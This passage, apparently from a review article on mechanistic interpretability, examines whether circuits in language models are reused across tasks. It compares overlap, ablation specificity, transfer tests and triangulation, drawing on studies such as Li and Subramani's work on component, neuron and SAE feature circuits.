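The combination of the repeat and reverse circuits may be able to echo simply because it contains nearly all of the echo circuit. About half of the echo circuit's activations also belong to the repeat circuit, and 46% belong to the reverse circuit, so the combination contains somewhere between half and nearly all of them. If it contains nearly all, its ability to echo is only weak evidence that the model builds echoing out of repeating and reversing.

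These experiments are still a good example of reuse because they show that one operation's circuit can carry out another. But the researchers trained the model only on these ten operations and their combinations, which strongly favored sharing parts between them. They acknowledge that the results may not extend to larger models and more varied tasks.

### Measuring consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani tested six more varied tasks in five language models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions. They asked whether each task's circuit was consistent, meaning that the same parts recur across examples, and whether it was specific, meaning that ablating it harms its own task more than ablating another task's circuit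 does.

As described earlier, their circuit for a task, or consensus circuit, contains the nodes that appear in at least a share P of the circuits for 1,000 separate examples. In the main results, each of those keeps the top 10% of nodes. Their measure of consistency is

Reuse@P = average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the consensus circuit

Suppose four examples have the circuits abcd, abce, abfg and ahij, where each letter is a node. At P = 50%, a node has to appear in at least two circuits, so the consensus is abc. It covers three of the four nodes in abcd and abce, two in abfg and one in ahij, so the reuse is (0.75 + 0.75 + 0.5 + 0.25) / 4 = 0.56. At P = 100%, only node a remains in the consensus, and the reuse falls to 0.25.

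A node can recur without mattering to the answer. Li and Subramani therefore ablated each consensus circuit on 200 new examples. For comparison, they ablated a random set from the rest of the model, which was meant to have the same number of heads and MLP blocks. They then calculated

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the full model

specificity gap = drop from ablating the task's own circuit − average drop from ablating the other five tasks' circuits

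In an invented example, a model scores 90% on addition, 75% with the random set ablated and 30% with the addition circuit ablated. The necessity is (75 − 30) / 90 = 0.5. Ablating the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points. If ablating the other tasks' circuits lowers it by 58 points on average, the specificity gap is 60 − 58 = 2 points. Ablating the addition circuit then does much more damage to addition than ablating the random set, but only slightly more than ablating another task's circuit.

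These are the results for circuits made of whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) and for circuits made of MLP neurons, with P = 50%. The researchers scored the nodes in two ways, with EAP-IG and with RelP, the method that Arora and colleagues used for their neuron circuits:

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
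| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Mean specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Component circuits were consistent across examples but hardly specific to their task. Neuron circuits varied much more, and the neurons that recurred in at least half of the examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit. Yet these neurons were task-specific, since ablating them damaged their own task much more than the others. IOI was an exception, because ablating its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. The results were similar when the researchers replaced activations with averages instead of zeros.

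The components in a circuit also depended on the scoring method. For the same task, the component circuits from EAP-IG and RelP had an average overlap of only 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. High overlap between tasks may therefore partly reflect which kinds of components a method tends to select.

Learned features did not resolve the trade-off. Li and Subramani tested SAE features only in Gemma 2 2B. Average reuse there was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, while components had at least 91% reuse on every task. Most of the improvement over neurons came from addition, where reuse was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. The specificity gap, as a share of the model's original accuracy, was 28.3% for features and 29.7% for neurons. The feature circuits were about a tenth the size of the neuron circuits, with an average of 226 features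 compared with 2,242 neurons.

### The components that every task shares

Component circuits overlap mainly because they contain so many MLP blocks. In Gemma 2 2B, an example's circuit has 24 components, and under EAP-IG nearly all of them are MLP blocks, of which the model has only 26. Two circuits that each contain 24 of the 26 must share at least 22, whatever the tasks are.

The size of the consensus circuit for addition also limits what the ablations can show. It contains 24 of Gemma 2 2B's 26 MLP blocks and all 28 in Llama 3.2 3B. Removing that much of a model would probably ruin its performance on any task, so a specificity gap near zero is unsurprising. The remaining components also include too few MLP blocks to form a properly matched random set, so a high necessity score may show only that MLP blocks matter more than attention heads.

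The study therefore gives strong evidence that circuits of this size and kind are uninformative about particular tasks. It gives weaker evidence that no smaller set of components is specific to one task, since the addition circuit was specific in most of the models when it included only the top 1% of components.

Addition also stood out when Li and Subramani compared pairs of tasks. For each task, they kept only the components that appeared in the circuit of every example, then separated those that both tasks shared from those in just one task's circuit. For most tasks, ablating the shared components reduced accuracy the most. For addition, ablating the components missing from the other task's circuit had a larger effect, removing 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

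In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to all six tasks' consensus circuits. Of these, 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. Li and Subramani looked at where the three heads attend from the last token:

- Head 4.10 sends 76% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, so it may be contributing little.
- Head 9.21 divides its attention between that marker and the prompt. On multiple-choice questions, it attends to the answer labels more than most heads do.
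- Head 15.18 attends mainly to the words that matter for the task, such as the digits in an addition problem and the names in an IOI sentence.

Head 15.18 shows how two tasks can share a part without sharing a method. Gathering relevant words is useful for both addition and IOI, but the model has to do different things with those words in each task. This evidence comes only from attention patterns, and the researchers left the 14 MLP blocks for later work.

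The training history of another model, OLMo 2 1B, also suggests that recurring components need not belong to a method for the task. Consistency was highest in the first 32 billion tokens of training and then fell. Accuracy on addition, the science questions and the colour questions stayed near chance for most of the main training run, so the model is very unlikely to have been reusing a method for solving them.

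### From overlap to a common method

Two tasks can share parts because their answers have the same form. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, heads chosen on symbolic prompts also affected the model's output on prompts in ordinary language. Both tasks required a yes-or-no answer, so the heads might weigh evidence in both or only help produce "yes" and "no".

Two tasks can have something in common even when their circuits overlap little. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, compared ten language and arithmetic tasks in five models. Most circuits had few edges in common, but some could still perform one another's tasks. The researchers suggest that a few edges are very important to several tasks. Jaccard overlap would understate their importance because it gives every edge the same weight.

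In the transfer tests, arithmetic circuits were mostly separate from language circuits. Circuits for calculating with numerals and with number words resembled each other, but a circuit for finding the first step in an expression such as 6 + 2 × 5 and a circuit for analysing sentence structure could not do each other's tasks. Some apparent transfer came from circuits that were too large. In Qwen3 8B, the circuits for converting between numerals and words transferred less when the researchers used the smallest circuit that still did its own task well.

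A model might also use different parts in a similar arrangement for different tasks. *Weight Patching* (2026) examined six tasks in which a model had to follow an instruction about its answer. The tasks had a similar arrangement of parts that form, pass on and carry out the instruction, but they shared few of the most important heads and neurons. When the researchers restored the neurons found on one task, performance usually recovered most on that task.

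Overlap can still be useful for prediction. de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, gave 13 models the same sums in numerals and in English, Spanish and Italian words. For each model and format, they selected the 1% of MLP units with the highest scores and measured the overlap with the units for numerals:

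| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with numerals | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 87.4% | – | – |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not statistically significant) |

All three overlaps are small, but two random selections of 1% would overlap by only about 0.005. Within a model, the problems it solved in words tended to rely more on the units for numerals. The model almost always got a problem wrong when it barely used those units, and was more likely, but far from certain, to get it right when it used them heavily.

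This is good evidence that the units for numerals help with sums in words, but, as de Varda and colleagues acknowledge, it does not identify the calculation those units perform. The amount of sharing also depends on how many neurons researchers include in each circuit. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), the overlap between sums, computer code and word problems was highest among a small set of top-ranked neurons and fell when the circuits included more.

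### General-purpose parts and split features

Li and Subramani reply to their own criticism of component circuits. They argue that a lack of specificity is a failure only if researchers expect each task to have its own circuit. A model might instead learn general operations, such as retrieving a word from the prompt, and use them for many tasks. Such operations could help it handle new tasks, and the shared components would then be worth studying for their own sake. This is plausible for a head like 15.18. To judge whether it is plausible for the MLP blocks, researchers would first have to find out which operations those blocks perform.

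Feature reuse may be low because larger dictionaries often split one general feature into several narrower ones. *Circuit Tracing* found no single feature for saying "during". Suppose a model always predicts "during" through one of ten narrower features, each active on a tenth of the examples. None would reach a 50% threshold, so the consensus circuit would include none of them. If a researcher grouped the ten into a supernode, it would appear in every example's circuit.

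To check whether feature splitting could explain their results, Li and Subramani used SAEs with four times as many features. Reuse stayed the same on IOI and the colour questions and fell slightly on addition. If splitting were the main cause, reuse would probably have fallen more. But the check covered only the three tasks with the highest reuse, and the smaller SAEs may already have split their features. It also didn't test whether grouping the features would raise reuse.

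In Li and Subramani's IOI experiment, ablating the 256 features that recurred across examples did not lower accuracy, but ablating each example's own most important features made the right name far less likely. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name change from one example to the next. This is a reason to try comparing supernodes across examples, because a supernode for "the repeated name" might recur even if the features for "John" and "Anna" do not.

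Grouping features into supernodes can make almost any circuit look consistent, because a large enough group, such as a whole MLP block, will contain some important feature on nearly every example. A fair test would choose the supernodes using some of the examples, then measure both reuse and specificity on others and compare the results with those for random groups of the same size.

Reuse may also be low because the scores are noisy, as Méloux and colleagues found in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025). With hundreds of thousands of neurons or features to rank, small errors could move many of them across the cut-off.

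Even a feature that recurs may not have the same effect each time. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) looked for SAE features that were consistently active in four translation settings, which differed in language pair and prompt language. In Gemma 2, between 42 and 83 features were consistently active in each setting, and 22 were consistently active in all four. The researchers treated this screening only as a first step, then tested whether a feature that seemed to start the translation still did so when the languages changed.

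### Comparing the evidence

Each way of comparing tasks supports a different claim:

| Evidence | What it can show | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | Both tasks depend on some of the same parts | Every task needs those parts |
| Ablating another task's circuit | Whether a set of parts matters more to one task than to another | The ablation ruins the whole model, or accuracy has no room to fall |
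| Transfer test | One task's circuit is enough to do another task | The circuit is large enough to contain both mechanisms |
| Combining circuits | Parts from two circuits can work together on a further task | The combination already contains the further task's circuit |
| Feature swap | Later steps can use information from a different prompt | The swap also carries other information, or works only at an unnatural strength |

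Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, shows that specificity can be hard to establish even with good controls. Huang selected the five heads in GPT-2 small with the largest effect on copying a repeated word. On new examples, ablating one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.051 for other heads in the same layers. To test whether the heads mattered especially for copying, Huang compared this with their effect on simple sums. GPT-2 small got none of the sums right, so ablation could lower the log-probability of the right answer but not the model's accuracy.

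The effect on copying was larger by 0.139, which was suggestive but within the range expected by chance. In a larger repeat of the experiment, the difference shrank to 0.056. The heads clearly matter for copying, but they may not be specific to it. In DistilGPT2, a smaller version of the model, the selected heads did pass the specificity test.

Even when ablating a head mainly harms one kind of task, that doesn't show what the head contributes. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, found five heads in Qwen2.5 7B that mattered for adding and subtracting times. Ablating them lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 on these problems, but by no more than 0.486 on any other kind of task. For the most important head, restoring its activation at the prompt tokens repaired 82% of the damage. These results suggest, but don't establish, that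 the head signals to the rest of the model which operation to perform.

If the head carried an instruction to add, moving its activation from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt should make the model add. This raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209. But the log-probability rose by 1.338 when the activation came from another subtraction prompt, which should not have favoured addition. The head was therefore carrying general information about the prompt, not an instruction to add.

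Quirke ran the full test on about 8 of 15 combinations of models and tasks and found no clean transfer in any. The same method detected reusable information in some control experiments, so it can find such information. Quirke does not claim that the models lack it elsewhere.

Replacing Texas with other places in the Dallas experiment meets a higher standard, because each of the five replacements produced the matching capital. But *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that a successful patch does not show that those parts are necessary or that the model has no other way to produce the answer.

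To test whether tasks share a mechanism, the most useful combination is a transfer test on small circuits and a swap that produces a specific, predicted answer. Makou and colleagues' transfer tests on variants of one task show why low overlap alone cannot rule out a shared mechanism.

### Triangulation

Long (2025), in *Triangulation as an Acceptance Rule for Multilingual Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposes a rule that combines several of these tests. The paper sets out the rule and a plan for experiments. One of its examples is translation into French, where the model may have to choose between masculine, feminine and inclusive forms. Researchers write sentences with the same meaning and the same required gender in English, German and Spanish. They accept a circuit for choosing the form only if it meets three conditions:

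1. **Necessity.** Ablating the circuit weakens the model's preference for the right form by at least a set amount.
2. **Sufficiency.** Patching in the circuit's activations from a sentence that requires a different gender shifts the output towards that gender.
3. **Invariance.** Both effects hold in every source language. Patching between two languages while keeping the gender the same changes little, and so does patching parts that only detect the language.

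The score is the share of interventions that have the predicted result, and it has to exceed a threshold in each language separately. Suppose the threshold is 0.8, and the scores are 0.92 for English, 0.88 for German and 0.63 for Spanish. The circuit fails because of its Spanish score, even though the average is 0.81. Long would test random circuits and circuits that respond only to irrelevant cues, then set the threshold high enough that few of them pass.

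The circuits for the three languages can contain different parts, and researchers can train a map that converts activations from one circuit to another before patching. Triangulation therefore tests whether the circuits behave alike under intervention, which is closer to the idea of a shared mechanism than overlap between their parts is.

The rule can still reject a correct circuit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that strict necessity and sufficiency are often hard to achieve because many behaviours depend on several redundant pathways. For example, a diagram of the IOI task with only the main name movers might fail the necessity test because the backup heads can take over. Several circuits could also pass because of redundancy, and Long accepts that the rule cannot show that a mechanism is unique. If the sentences accidentally differ in meaning, the test can reject a correct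 circuit or pass an incorrect one.

Triangulation also compares versions of one task and does not require the circuit to be specific to that task. A circuit that contained most of the model would probably pass, since ablating it would destroy the behaviour in every language and patching it would transfer almost everything. Comparing it with random circuits would reveal the problem only if they were equally large. This is a practical concern because Li and Subramani's component circuits for addition include nearly all the MLP blocks. Researchers would therefore also need to measure how much ablating a circuit damages unrelated tasks.
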